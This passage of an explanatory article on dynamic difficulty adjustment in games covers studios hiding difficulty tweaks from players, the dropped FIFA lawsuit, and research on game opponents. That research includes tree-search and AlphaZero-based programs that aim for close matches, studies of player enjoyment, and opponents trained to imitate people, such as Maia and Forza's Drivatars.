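The timing of the updates does not solve this problem. Players did not choose when the updates came out, but each update changed many things at once, and those with the most deception usually also added the most new content. Yang found the highest share of positive reviews, 96.2%, for versions with a lot of deception that few reviewers mentioned. This may be because people who like an update complain less, not because the deception was well hidden. Yang warns against reading the results as advice to conceal deception as far as possible.

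The study shows at most that versions whose reviewers mentioned deception more often tended to get slightly worse reviews. To find out whether noticing an adjustment changes players' opinions, researchers would need to randomly choose which players learn about it.

### Should designers tell players?

Designers who hide an adjustment can argue that knowing about it would spoil the player's sense of achievement. A player who beats a difficult enemy on the twentieth attempt and feels proud may no longer feel that she won if she learns that the game weakened the enemy after the nineteenth. Hiding the adjustment also makes it harder for players to exploit. And it can benefit players who would refuse help if the game offered it, as the hidden clock may have done for those who were falling behind.

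The player's pride rests on a false belief, which weakens the argument about achievement. She thinks she beat the enemy at full strength, and that may be what she wanted to do. Denisova and Cairns point out that some games, such as *Super Meat Boy*, are all about a high level of challenge, and that lowering it could "destroy the point of the game". Someone who buys such a game has not agreed to have it made easier without their knowledge.

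Players also cannot judge whose interests a hidden adjustment serves. GamesRadar+'s *Uncharted difficulty was tuned to "slow the player down"* quotes a Naughty Dog designer as saying that the adventure game slowed players down "if they were too good". He explained, "We can't charge 60 bucks for a 5-hour game". PlayGround.ru's *Dynamic difficulty in the first Uncharted*, a Russian news report, identifies him as Benson Russell and says the system was meant to disguise how short the game was.

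A skilled player might have enjoyed the extra resistance. But Russell's reason concerns the price of the game, and would apply even if the player would rather have finished sooner. The argument that deception can benefit the player does not cover a case like this. A player who knew about the system could at least have decided whether a game lengthened in this way was worth playing.

A studio can get players' consent without announcing every change. Before play, it could explain that the game adjusts its difficulty and why, and let players switch the adjustment off. It could keep the exact rule secret, which would make the system harder to exploit. That secrecy would still matter to some players, but they could choose whether to accept it.

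### When players suspect an honest game

Hidden adjustments in some games also give players a reason to distrust other games. Electronic Arts (EA), one of the largest game publishers, faced a lawsuit over a suspicion much like the one about *Puzzle Quest*.

The lawsuit concerned Ultimate Team, a mode in EA's football, American football and ice hockey games. Players build a team from cards that represent athletes, and they can buy packs of random cards, a type of purchase known as a loot box. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Lawsuit alleging FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' shenanigans has been dropped* reports that some fans had believed for several years that the *FIFA* football series manipulated matches.

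In November 2020, three people sued EA on behalf of a larger group of players. According to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*, they claimed that EA secretly made athletes perform worse than their listed abilities so that players would buy more packs, hoping to find better ones.

EA did own a patent on DDA technology, which made the claim more believable. GamesIndustry.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' loot box lawsuit against EA dropped* says EA described the technology as a way to stop players from getting too bored or frustrated, and so keep them playing. The plaintiffs suspected EA was using it to sell cards.

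EA denied using the technology in these games. It gave the plaintiffs detailed technical information and let them speak to its engineers. The plaintiffs then dropped the case on February 11, 2021, according to PocketGamer.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped*. EA wrote in *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that the technology "never was in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and never will be".

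No court ruled on the claim, and the public has only EA's account of what the plaintiffs learned. But the plaintiffs would have had good reason to continue if the information had supported their claim, so their withdrawal is good evidence for EA's denial. EA still had to defend itself in court and show the plaintiffs its technical records. Meanwhile, players who believed the theory had spent years wondering whether they had lost fairly.

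Players could not easily detect a hidden adjustment from their own results. If it cut a player's chance of winning from 60% to 50%, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 200 matches, even if the player knew that the fair chance was 60%. In practice, nobody knows this figure, because it depends on the opponents, the team and how well the player is playing that week.

PlayGround.ru's *Magic: The Gathering Arena developers refute the myth of a rigged win rate* describes a similar denial by another studio, Wizards of the Coast, in response to long-standing suspicions that its online card game secretly manipulates match results.

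Some people now look for evidence in the games' code. Mobilegamer.biz's *New 'decompilation' videos allege Monopoly Go borrows from slot machines* (2026) reports on Ayo Omolewa, a data scientist who says he has taken apart several popular mobile games. In November 2026, he alleged that one of them, *Royal Kingdom*, secretly makes levels harder. The allegation remains unproven. Code can show that a game contains an adjustment, but a suggestive name in the code does not show whether or when the game uses it.

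Studios that don't secretly adjust their games would benefit if players could confirm this without a lawsuit. For instance, a studio could let an independent expert inspect its game and publish the conclusion, while keeping the code private. A promise alone is less convincing, because a studio that was secretly adjusting its game could make the same promise.

### Letting players choose

A studio can avoid much of this trouble by letting players set the difficulty themselves. A player who wants an easier game can then choose one and has no reason to lose on purpose. Players also don't have to wonder whether the game helped them.

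Smeddinck, Mandryk and colleagues, in *How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?* (2016), tested whether such a choice improves the experience. In their first experiment, 40 people played a game in which they flew a bird as high as possible while collecting items and avoiding enemies. Half used a gamepad and half flapped their arms in front of a camera. Everyone tried three ways of setting the difficulty, playing three one-minute rounds with each:

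- choosing one of five levels from a menu
- choosing how big a boost the bird's jetpack gave at the start, with bigger boosts leading to a harder game
- leaving the program to adjust the difficulty according to their recent rounds

The second experiment had 18 participants and used *fl0w*, a game about a small creature that eats its way through the layers of an imaginary sea. Deeper layers were harder. Players could change layers through a menu or by catching a special piece of food, or the game could move them automatically.

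| Average rating, out of 5 | Menu | Choice within the game | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, bird game | 2.90 | 3.07 | 2.68 |
| Enjoyment, bird game | 3.38 | 3.34 | 3.30 |
| Autonomy, *fl0w* | 3.17 | 3.06 | 2.84 |
| Enjoyment, *fl0w* | 3.82 | 3.67 | 3.64 |

Autonomy, the player's sense of acting freely, was lowest with automatic adjustment in both games. The only statistically significant differences were between automatic adjustment and the jetpack in the bird game, and between automatic adjustment and the menu in *fl0w*. Neither enjoyment nor immersion differed significantly in either game.

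Smeddinck and colleagues had expected menus to interrupt players and make them less immersed, but found no sign of this. In *fl0w*, choosing the difficulty within the game was the most frustrating option, perhaps because players had to chase the special food before they could change layers. A plain menu may therefore work as well as a cleverer design. However, these were short sessions of simple games, and an interruption might matter more to someone deep in a long story.

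In interviews after the first experiment, about three-quarters of the players said they liked being able to change the settings. Nine spoke positively about automatic adjustment and six negatively. These opinions help explain why studios might offer both, even though the ratings give little reason to expect either to increase enjoyment much.

Players who can choose their own settings may not choose suitable ones. Some participants in the bird game worked their way up from the easiest level, others stayed in the middle, and three chose at random in some rounds. The experiment required a choice before every round, which may have encouraged this, whereas players at home can keep a setting they like.

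Studios sometimes find that the challenge they consider reasonable excludes too many people. *Lies of P*, an action game in a genre known for being hard, originally had no difficulty settings. GamesRadar+'s *Soulslike prince Lies of P added difficulty settings* reports that the studio introduced them after its own developers struggled to beat the game. One of them said, "Most couldn't even make it halfway."

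Assist settings give players more precise control than a choice between easy and hard because each one changes a single part of the game. *Homeworld 3*, for example, lets players make their mothership invulnerable. A player who enjoys planning battles but hates losing hours of progress can remove that risk and leave the enemy at full strength. A DDA system would have to infer from her results whether she minded the lost progress or the strength of the enemy.

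After several defeats, a program could offer to weaken the enemy. Players who wanted to win without help could refuse, and those who were only frustrated could accept. The offer might hurt a player's pride. Smeddinck and colleagues wondered whether realizing that they needed an easier setting would make people feel less competent. They found no significant difference in feelings of competence between the three methods, but they did not test an offer made right after a defeat.

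Assist settings are harder to use when people play against each other, because an advantage for one player is a disadvantage for the other. Friends can agree on a handicap before they start, as golfers do. Strangers in an online match usually can't, so a studio that wants a close contest has to set the handicap itself or match players more evenly.

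## Opponents that aim for a close match, and whether players enjoy it more

A studio has more control over a match when a program plays one side, because the program can adjust its handicap slightly with every move. Researchers have built board-game programs designed to finish nearly level with their opponents instead of beating them. Two experiments with players used one such program to test flow theory's claim that people enjoy a game most when its difficulty matches their skill.

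### Choosing a move by playing out the game

For one of these experiments, reported in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023) wrote a two-player game called *Explorers vs Owls*. The board is a grid of hexagonal tiles with one to three coins on each. Each side has three pieces, which move in straight lines. A piece collects the coins on the tile where it lands, and the tile it leaves turns to lava, so the board shrinks. A piece that cannot move leaves the board, and when no pieces remain, the side with more coins wins. Only the starting layout depends on chance.

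The computer player uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method that also helped AlphaGo beat top human Go players. The program builds a tree of possible moves, the replies to those moves, the replies to those, and so on. It does this by repeating four steps:

1. Selection: the program starts at the current position and follows the branches it has already explored. At each fork, it favours moves that have led to high rewards, but also gives some priority to moves it has rarely tried, much as the *Nightingale* director did with quests.
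2. Expansion: when it reaches the end of the explored part, it adds one new move at random.
3. Simulation: it plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, then calculates the reward for the final position.
4. Backpropagation: it uses that reward to update its estimate for every move along the path.

Cutting and colleagues had the program repeat these steps 7,500 times before each move. A single random game is poor evidence about a move, but the average of many is better, and the selection step runs more of the later simulations on promising branches. The program doesn't need a formula for judging a half-finished game, because every simulation runs to the end.

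With the usual reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the program chooses the move that seems most likely to win.

### Aiming for a chosen score

Cutting and colleagues made the program aim for a different result by changing its reward but not its search. They defined the player's margin as the player's score minus the program's, so a positive margin is a win for the player. The reward is highest when the final margin is closest to a target the researchers choose.

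A simple version of such a reward, with invented numbers, might be:

reward = 1 − |margin − target| / 20, or 0 if this is negative

Suppose the program is considering three moves and has simulated four games after each. The last four columns give the average reward under four objectives.

| Program's move | Player's margin in the simulated games | Win | Target 0 | Target +15 | Target −15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
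| Trap one of the player's pieces | −18, −16, −14, −12 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Collect coins in the middle | −3, −2, +1, +4 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Strand one of its own pieces | +10, +14, +16, +20 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0 |

A program that aims to win traps the player's piece. With a target of 0, it collects coins in the middle, and with a target of +15, it strands its own piece. With a target of −15, it also traps the player's piece, but to win by 15 points rather than simply to win. If a fourth move led to a 30-point victory for the program, the program that aims to win would rate it as highly as the trap, while the program with a target of −15 would give it a reward of only 0.25.

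The program averages rewards rather than margins. If a move led to a 20-point win for the player half the time and a 20-point loss the other half, its average margin would match a target of 0, but its average reward would be zero because neither result is close to the target. The program therefore favors moves that reliably lead to a final margin near the target.

The program does not need an estimate of the player's skill. When the player makes a bad move, more of the simulated games end in big victories for the program, so it picks a weaker move to bring the result back towards the target. It responds to a good move by playing better. This creates the same problem as rubber-banding, because the program cancels out much of what a player gains by playing well.

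### AlphaDDA: weakening a strong program

Other researchers have started from programs that already play at a superhuman level. *AlphaDDA* (Fujita, 2022) adapts AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. AlphaZero combines MCTS with a neural network that estimates from the board position who will win, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Fujita tried three versions of AlphaDDA, all of which use this estimate to adjust how well they play.

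AlphaDDA1 runs fewer simulations when it is winning. For Connect4, the game of dropping discs into a grid to line up four, Fujita's settings give:

number of simulations = 10^(2.8 − 2*v*), rounded up, with a maximum of 200

Here *v* is the average estimate over the last three positions. In an even game, where *v* is 0, the formula gives 631, so the program runs 200 simulations, the maximum. It runs 64 when *v* is 0.5, 10 when *v* is 0.9 and 7 when *v* is 1. AlphaZero's strength at Connect4 hardly changes above about 40 simulations, so AlphaDDA1 plays at close to full strength until *v* reaches about 0.6.

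AlphaDDA2 weakens its neural network by randomly switching off units, up to 95% of them in the part that produces the final estimates. It switches off more units the further ahead it is. AlphaDDA3 leaves the network and the number of simulations unchanged but changes which moves the search favors. If recent positions have been good for the program, the search favors moves that lead to an equally bad position.

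This table shows AlphaDDA's wins, losses and draws in 100 games of Connect4 against each of five opponents.

| Opponent | AlphaDDA1 | AlphaDDA2 | AlphaDDA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2–2–96 | 1–19–80 | 0–72–28 |
| MCTS with 300 simulations | 22–76–2 | 29–67–4 | 0–100–0 |
| MCTS with 100 simulations | 46–54–0 | 55–42–3 | 1–98–1 |
| MCTS with 50 simulations | 58–41–1 | 79–20–1 | 2–95–3 |
| Random moves | 98–2–0 | 100–0–0 | 46–49–5 |

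AlphaDDA1 did best overall, but it won only 22 games against one opponent and 58 against another. Averages can also hide lopsided results. AlphaDDA1 won 69% of its games against another program, but it won 94% when it moved first and 44% when it moved second.

AlphaDDA3 could match only the random player. Fujita explains that it worsens its own position to avoid winning, and then cannot recover near the end even when it starts choosing better moves.

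AlphaDDA1 and AlphaDDA2 have the opposite limitation. Neither can lose often enough to a random player, because the trained network plays better than chance even with a single simulation or with 95% of those units switched off. This could matter for real beginners, since some people who played *Infected* lost even when the computer moved at random.

During a game, AlphaDDA needs only the board, not information about its opponent. But Fujita chose its settings by trying many combinations against five other programs and keeping those that came closest to equal wins and losses. A studio would have to repeat this search for each game, and settings chosen against programs might not suit people, who make different mistakes.

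### Minibal: preferring a small win

AlphaDDA1 still plays to win with the simulations it has left. *Minibal* instead changes the objective, as the target score does in *Explorers vs Owls*. It builds on minimax, a search method that assumes each side will choose its best move. Ordinary minimax chooses the move that leads to the highest value, where positive values favour the program and negative values favour its opponent.

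The paper tests two ways of changing this choice. One version takes the move whose value is nearest to zero. The other takes the move with the smallest positive value, and accepts a negative one only if it has no alternative. If the available moves have values of −0.05, +0.10 and +0.80, ordinary minimax chooses +0.80, the nearest-to-zero version chooses −0.05, and the smallest-win version chooses +0.10.

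In the main test, these programs played seven board games, including chess and international draughts. They used strong neural networks to evaluate positions, while their opponents used ordinary minimax with much weaker networks. Each program played 5,600 matches, with 20 seconds per move.

| Program | Won | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimax | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Nearest to zero | 1% | 30% | 69% |
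| Smallest win | 21% | 54% | 24% |

The nearest-to-zero version usually lost, but mostly by a narrow margin. The paper's tentative explanation is that this version too often chooses slightly losing positions, giving a weaker opponent many chances to turn them into wins. Preferring slightly winning positions leaves room for small errors in the program's estimates.

The smallest-win version sometimes passes up an obvious win for a move it estimates to be only slightly winning. A player who notices this might feel that the program is letting them win. The paper suggests making the program take any win it has already proved. This change moved its win rate from 3 percentage points below its loss rate to about 10 points above it.

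Minibal has no settings to tune and needs no earlier games against the same opponent, but it works better against some opponents than others. Against a basic MCTS program without a neural network, the smallest-win version won far too often with 20 seconds per move, with a win rate 38 percentage points above its loss rate. With one second per move, it won 27% of its matches and lost 25%. Designers could therefore adjust the balance by changing the thinking time, but they would need some idea of the opponent's strength to choose a suitable limit.

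According to *Minibal*, closer matches are "inherently more engaging for human players". This is the assumption that experiments with people needed to test.

### Testing three target scores on 311 players

Cutting and colleagues tested it with *Explorers vs Owls*. They recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and registered their predictions in advance. They excluded 57 of the 368 people who finished, nearly all because their computers took too long to calculate the opponent's moves.

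The remaining 311 played a short tutorial and then two full games, each lasting two or three minutes. The program aimed for the player to win by 15 points in the easy group, draw in the balanced group, and lose by 15 in the hard group. The researchers chose 15 because it was about half a typical score and players in a pilot study could clearly feel the difference.

Players then rated how much control they felt over the game and answered seven questions about how much they enjoyed it. On this questionnaire's usual scale, the total ranges from 7 to 49. Finally, the researchers told the players they had done enough to be paid and asked if they wanted to play again.

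| | Easy | Balanced | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 100 | 109 | 102 |
| Target margin | +15 | 0 | −15 |
| Median margin | +18 | −1 | −15 |
| Players who won | 100% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| Players who drew | 0% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Players who lost | 0% | 63.3% | 94.1% |
| Average sense of control | 78.7 | 72.8 | 71.9 |
| Average enjoyment | 39.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| Chose to play again | 20% | 29% | 30% |

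The program came very close to its targets, but the groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment (p = 0.28) or in the share of players who chose to play again (p = 0.18). Their sense of control also did not differ significantly, which suggests that players either did not notice the manipulation or did not mind it more in one group than another.

The enjoyment result is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit from aiming for a draw. The balanced group's average was 0.2 points below the midpoint between the other two groups' averages. This result would be unlikely if the balanced game were really more enjoyable than the other two by more than about 1.7 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

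The evidence about playing again is weaker. The balanced group's true replay rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 percentage points below the easy group's to 21 points above it, and a 21-point difference would matter a great deal to a studio.

Cutting and colleagues also found a small relation between winning and choosing to play again, which they took as broadly consistent with the idea that easier games keep people playing. That relation is hard to reconcile with the figures for each group. All 100 players in the easy group won, but only 20 of them played again. About 20 people won in the other two groups combined. Winners overall could have played again more often than everyone else only if at least 13 of those 20 did, but only about 30% of all the people in those two groups played again. The relation may well run the other way, with people who lost or drew being more likely to play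 again.

### A draw is not an even chance of winning

In the "balanced" group, the program won about five times as often as the player among games that had a winner. Yet the average margin was only −0.06 points. This is possible if players usually lost by a point or two and occasionally won by more.

The program's reward depended on how close the result was to the target, and a range of narrow results counted as close enough, including small wins for either side. The reward did not require players to win half the time, so a program can meet its target while nearly always winning by one point. The nearest-to-zero version of Minibal also aimed for level scores, yet it lost 69% of its matches and won 1%.

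Whether this matters for flow theory depends on what balance means. Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura wrote that people enjoy experiences "in the neighbourhood of a 50/50 balance", but, as Cutting and colleagues point out, Csikszentmihalyi did not specify what the 50/50 refers to. If it means that the two sides finish with similar scores, the experiment tested the claim directly. If it means an equal chance of winning and losing, no group came near it. The win rates were 100%, 13% and 6%, and counting a draw as half a win raises the balanced group's rate to only 25%.

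Enjoyment could therefore peak at a win rate that the experiment didn't test. If it were highest when players won about 55% of their games and fell equally on either side, players who always won and players who won 10% of the time would enjoy the game about equally, as they did in the experiment. A fourth group that won about half its games would have tested this.

Flow theory also mostly concerns how balanced a game feels to the player, not the score. In the second experiment of *Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour* (Deterding and Cutting, 2023), 309 people played five matches of a similar game against a program that aimed to win, draw or lose. Players found the game most balanced when the program aimed for a draw, but the program's aim did not affect how they behaved. Their ratings of the experience also did not consistently show the predicted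 peak in the middle.

Deterding and Cutting concluded that balance probably matters less for engagement than designers commonly believe. They also found that the predictions of flow theory and self-determination theory, another influential account of motivation, are too imprecise for an experiment to test severely. If the best ratio of difficulty to skill is left unspecified, a theory's supporters can always suggest that it lay between the ratios tested.

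### Evidence for an optimum

Flow theory appears well supported, but much of the evidence comes from asking people how hard a task was, how skilled they were and how much they enjoyed it. Cutting and colleagues cite a review of 28 studies, all of which measured the balance between difficulty and skill this way. People who enjoyed a game may be more inclined to call its difficulty "about right". Some studies took their measure of balance from the same flow questionnaire they used to measure the result.

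*The Importance of Challenge for the Enjoyment of Intrinsically Motivated, Goal-Directed Activities* (Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi, 2012) found that internet chess players tended to enjoy a game more when it felt more challenging. The study also measured balance objectively, by the value of the pieces each side had on the board. According to Cutting and colleagues, players enjoyed games most when the two sides were close and less when either was far ahead.

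These people were playing a game they liked against opponents they had chosen, which makes the study more realistic than an experiment with paid strangers. But nobody assigned them at random to close or one-sided games. Close games may also last longer or contain fewer embarrassing blunders, and players may enjoy them for reasons like these.

Csikszentmihalyi later helped run a similar study with video games, in which an experimenter stopped play at particular score ratios and asked players about their experience. The study found the same pattern, although Cutting and colleagues warn that the experimenter could have influenced the results.

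Players also seem to be more absorbed at medium difficulty, though absorption is not the same as enjoyment. In an experiment in *Time flies when you're having flow*, people judged 50-second intervals to be shorter during a medium challenge than during an easy or a hard one. They made these judgments during the task, so the result does not rely on them remembering how absorbed they were.

An experiment in which people played each other also supports making matches closer. Altimira and colleagues projected a table-tennis table onto a surface and changed the size of each player's half according to the score. Robb and Zhang report that this made scores closer and that players rated their engagement higher than without any adjustment. The players faced other people, though, and both could presumably see the handicap, so a close game against a program that secretly holds back might feel quite different.

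### Ratings of 260,000 game levels

The largest body of evidence comes from players' ratings of levels made by other players. In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz analysed such ratings for a puzzle game, a racing game and a platform game. In all three, levels of intermediate difficulty got the best ratings overall.

| | *Robozzle* (puzzles) | *Trackmania* (racing) | *Super Mario Maker* (platforms) |
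|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 7,994 | 138,662 | 115,032 |
| Votes | 376,341 | 614,770 | 795,313 |
| Measure of difficulty | Players' ratings | Category chosen by the level's creator | Share of players who failed to finish |
| Measure of enjoyment | Share of votes that were positive | Total number of awards | Share of players who gave a star |

The measures differ in quality. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that *Robozzle* players may have called levels "intermediate" because they enjoyed them. In *Trackmania*, a track's total awards depend on how many people play it as well as how much they like it, so medium-difficulty tracks may have won more awards just because more people tried them.

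The best measures come from *Super Mario Maker* and are based on more than 32 million attempts. Players liked levels of medium difficulty, but they also liked very easy levels, which they preferred to slightly harder ones. They gave levels better ratings when the difficulty was about what the creators' labels had led them to expect.

None of these measures compares a level's difficulty with the skill of the person playing it. A level that half of all players finish may still be trivial for an expert and impossible for a beginner. Players also chose what to play, and the people who make medium levels may be better designers than those who make extremely hard ones. The ratings are therefore good evidence about which levels are popular, but weaker evidence about whether the same player would enjoy a level more if a program adjusted its difficulty.

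### Games that people played longer when they were easier

Other experiments did not find that players prefer a moderate challenge. Lomas, Patel and colleagues tested this idea in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* by varying the difficulty of an online maths game. The easier the game was, the longer people played. A study of children learning to read, which Cutting and colleagues also mention, found no difference in engagement between success rates of 60% and 80%.

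*Is difficulty overrated?*, a follow-up to the maths experiment, randomly assigned a difficulty level to some players and let others choose their own. Its three experiments covered more than 20,000 play sessions. Players who were assigned a level again played for longer when the game was easier. But among players who chose their own, engagement was highest at medium difficulty.

Whether players chose the difficulty themselves could explain some of the disagreement. The chess players chose their opponents and the *Super Mario Maker* players chose their levels, while Cutting and colleagues set the difficulty without telling players. Someone who picks a medium level may feel more committed to it, and knows that they lost because they chose something challenging.

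However, the players who chose a medium level may also have differed from those who chose an easy one. Someone who picks the easiest setting may be less interested in maths games and would have stopped early at any difficulty. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask every player which level they want, then give a random half their choice and assign the rest a level at random. In their earlier experiments on difficulty menus, Smeddinck and colleagues found that choosing a setting did not make games significantly more enjoyable.

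### Did payment, novelty or short sessions hide the effect?

Participants in the experiment by Cutting and colleagues were paid, so some may have treated the game as a job to finish. Payment could have made all three groups less sensitive to difficulty and kept people in the hard group from leaving, whereas beginners who lost heavily at *Infected* could quit at any time, and many did. But about a quarter of the paid players chose to continue after their work was done, and average enjoyment was high in every group, so most probably didn't treat the game as just a job.

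The game may have been so new and unusual that everyone liked it regardless of difficulty, which would have outweighed any effect of balance. The scores still had room to differ, because the average was about 11 points below the maximum. If novelty did outweigh balance, balance may matter little in the first few minutes of a new game but more once players are used to it.

Two full games are also too few to show what happens after weeks of play. The second experiment had five matches, which makes this explanation a little less likely but doesn't rule it out. A player might happily lose five matches to an unfamiliar opponent but give up after losing fifty.

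### When the opponent hides the player's progress

Players may care more about getting better than about having a close match. Brändle and colleagues tested a theory that people enjoy an activity as long as they are learning from it. Like Koster's account of fun as the learning of patterns, this theory predicts that players will usually prefer medium difficulty.

According to this theory, an opponent that adapts perfectly could spoil the fun while keeping the scores level. Suppose a player learns to trap the program's pieces, which would improve their result by 10 points against an opponent of fixed strength. A program that aims for a draw will also play 10 points better, so the player will see the same narrow result as before.

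This matches *Explorers vs Owls*, where the typical change in a player's margin between the first full game and the last was at most one point in each group. Cutting and colleagues suggest that their program may have hidden players' progress and so obscured a real effect. Brändle and colleagues go further and cite the experiment as support for the learning theory.

This support is weak because the experiment had no comparison group that could see its progress. Players whose margins improved enjoyed the game no more than others (r = 0.04), although the margin is a poor measure of learning when the opponent keeps adjusting. Players may also have made little progress for the opponent to hide, since they played only two short games.

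Brändle and colleagues tested the theory more directly with a guessing game. In *Leveling up fun*, 98 people guessed which number a virtual machine would produce next. Some machines produced nearly the same number every time, while others were almost random. After three guesses, players could move on to another machine whenever they liked, and their pay did not depend on their accuracy.

The researchers simulated an ideal learner who keeps estimating the machine's average and leaves once new numbers hardly change the estimate. This learner stays longest with machines that vary moderately. People also stayed longest with a machine between the extremes. Its variance was 1, so most of its numbers were within one or two of the average.

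However, how well the theory fits the result depends on how much variation players expected beforehand. If the simulated learner starts by expecting a variance of 10, then a variance of 1 counts as small, and the learner soon has nothing more to learn. The fit is better if players expected less variation than the simulated learner did, but the researchers had to infer players' expectations from the machines they had already seen.

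In another experiment, 44 people uncovered hidden point values on a series of grids. They stayed longer on grids whose patterns were neither too simple nor too irregular, as the theory predicts. But they also stayed longer on grids with higher values, even though the points earned them nothing. So people seem to enjoy success as well as learning, which may be why the easiest *Super Mario Maker* levels were popular.

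### What designers can still use

Studios can build opponents that produce close results. Aiming for a target score works in games where the margin of victory is meaningful, and the smallest-win version of Minibal shows that a program can do well against weaker opponents it hasn't played before. But these experiments give little reason to expect a close score to make a new game more enjoyable in the first few minutes. A small studio may be better off spending its time on the game itself than on perfecting its opponent's balance.

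Designers who aim for balance should decide separately how often players should win and how close the games should be. A player who loses nine matches out of ten by a single point will have a very different experience from one who wins every other match by 15 points, and only the second has even odds. A program that aims for a draw in every match controls the margin but leaves the win rate to chance. It could control both by aiming for the player to win some matches narrowly and lose others narrowly. But each match would then have an intended winner, and players who found out might resent that more than an honest defeat.

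Designers can avoid this by offering several opponents of fixed strength and letting players choose among them. A player who loses to the third opponent in March and beats it in April can see that she has improved. Accurate labels would help too, because players in *Super Mario Maker* preferred levels that were as hard as they expected. Fixed opponents give players choice and visible progress, which the adapting opponents in these experiments did not, but this does not prove that fixed opponents are more fun.

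In educational games, adapting the difficulty can also improve learning. Robb and Zhang describe an experiment with a Spanish-language game in which students learned significantly more when the difficulty was adjusted to each student than when it rose steadily, although the adjustment did not increase motivation.

For a game that people play for months, a studio could compare the two approaches directly by randomly assigning new players to one of two opponents. One would always aim for a close match, and the other would stay at the level of the player's first few games until the player asked for a harder one. Asking both groups after a month how much they still enjoyed playing would test the effect of visible progress far better than two games in one sitting. The studio would also need to survey players who had quit, because otherwise it would hear only from those who liked the game enough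 to stay.

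## Opponents trained to behave like people

An opponent can keep the score close and still play in a way no person would, as weakened chess programs do. Some developers have therefore tried to train opponents to play like people.

Developers have two main methods for training opponents to behave like people. In imitation learning, they record people playing and train a model to do what those people did in similar situations. In reinforcement learning, a program plays the game many times and adjusts its behaviour to increase a reward. To make the opponent more human, developers add rewards or penalties for style or manners to the usual reward for winning.

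Each method uses a different proxy for a good opponent. Developers who use imitation assume that players will enjoy an opponent that resembles the people in the recordings, including their faults. Those who reward manners instead assume they can turn good behaviour into a formula without leaving loopholes.

### Predicting a person's next move

Chess suits imitation because websites store millions of games along with the players' ratings. Researchers from the University of Toronto, Cornell University and Microsoft used such games to train Maia, a chess program they released in 2020. Maia predicts the move a person would make, whereas most chess programs look for the best move. The researchers built nine versions from games at nine levels of skill, and each version was best at predicting players near its own level. At best, the predictions matched the person's move about half the time. Maia-2,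 which followed in 2024, covers the whole range of skill with a single model.

A program that predicts people's moves well is not guaranteed to be a realistic opponent. Suppose that in every position, 60% of beginners find a sound move and the other 40% make various mistakes. A typical beginner will make four mistakes in ten moves, but a program that always plays the most common move will make none.

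Developers can have the program choose each move as often as people do, which restores the mistakes. But the program then makes each mistake independently, so it lacks the habits of a real beginner, who may keep overlooking the same kind of attack. An observant player could learn to exploit such a habit.

### Drivatars that copied bad driving

*Forza Motorsport 5* (2013), a racing game by Turn 10 Studios, used imitation on a much larger scale. According to Xbox Wire's *How “Forza Motorsport 5” is Defining New Generation Racing* (2013), the game recorded each player's decisions, from which car they chose to how they drove. Microsoft's servers turned these records into a "Drivatar", a computer-controlled driver that other players could download and race against.

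Dan Greenawalt, the game's director, illustrated the method with a driver who suddenly brakes in front of another car. In an interview quoted by Operation Sports, he said the system did not need to identify this manoeuvre, only to detect that, say, 300,000 people out of a million did it, and where.

A system like this can learn bad habits in the same way. Greenawalt said that players cut corners and the Drivatars learned to do so too, according to ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5’s Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI*. Shortly before the game's release, he promised that Drivatars would not copy trolls or cheaters, according to GamingBolt's *Forza Motorsport 5’s Drivatar Won’t Emulate Cheaters, Divided into Seven Difficulty Levels* (2013). Softpedia's *Players can choose less violent AI for their competitors* reported that Turn 10 let players choose less violent Drivatars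 in the next game in the series.

Wccftech adds that the system also copied "unsafe drivers", which could turn a race into something like a demolition derby. Greenawalt's comments support the claim about corner-cutting more directly than the one about dangerous driving, and none of these reports shows how common either was. But even a small share of dangerous drivers would affect many races. If one player in 20 drove dangerously, a race against 15 faithful copies of random players would include at least one dangerous driver about 54% of the time.

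Drivatars no longer learn from players in the 2023 game *Forza Motorsport*, according to Gamer Matters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive*. Turn 10 instead used machine learning to find fast ways to drive every combination of track, car and weather. According to Wccftech, the studio wanted the fastest possible AI without rubber-banding or other cheats, and gave it 19 driving lines for each combination. The previous game had three, which developers added by hand.

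Players still complained about the driving. Top Gear quotes Turn 10 acknowledging reports that the new Drivatars braked abruptly, and too hard on mild corners. Turn 10's *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* explains that Drivatars in traffic often left their usual line to look for another, which could make them collide or drive off the track. So dropping imitation removed one source of bad driving, but Turn 10 still had to teach Drivatars how to behave around other cars.

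### Playing against your own strategy

Drivatars raced against the friends of the people they copied. In *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem*, Smid, van der Putten and Plaat (2025) tested an opponent that copies the player it is facing. They built a simplified version of the mobile game *Fire Emblem Heroes*, in which two teams of four fighters take turns on a grid of 48 squares. The researchers hoped players would have to keep changing their tactics to beat a copy of their own strategy.

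Twelve experienced strategy players first played five rounds against a simple enemy that always attacked when it could. The researchers recorded six of the players and trained a separate model on each player's moves. Each model first learned to copy the moves directly. It then earned rewards for moves that a second network could not distinguish from the player's, as well as for defeating enemies and winning. In preliminary tests, a model that learned only from the game's rewards, without imitating any player, scored best.

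Six participants then played five rounds against the model of their own play, while the other six played against a model of someone else's. After each session, everyone answered nine questions about their satisfaction, with a maximum total score of 45.

| Average satisfaction, out of 45 | Simple enemy | Imitating enemy | Change |
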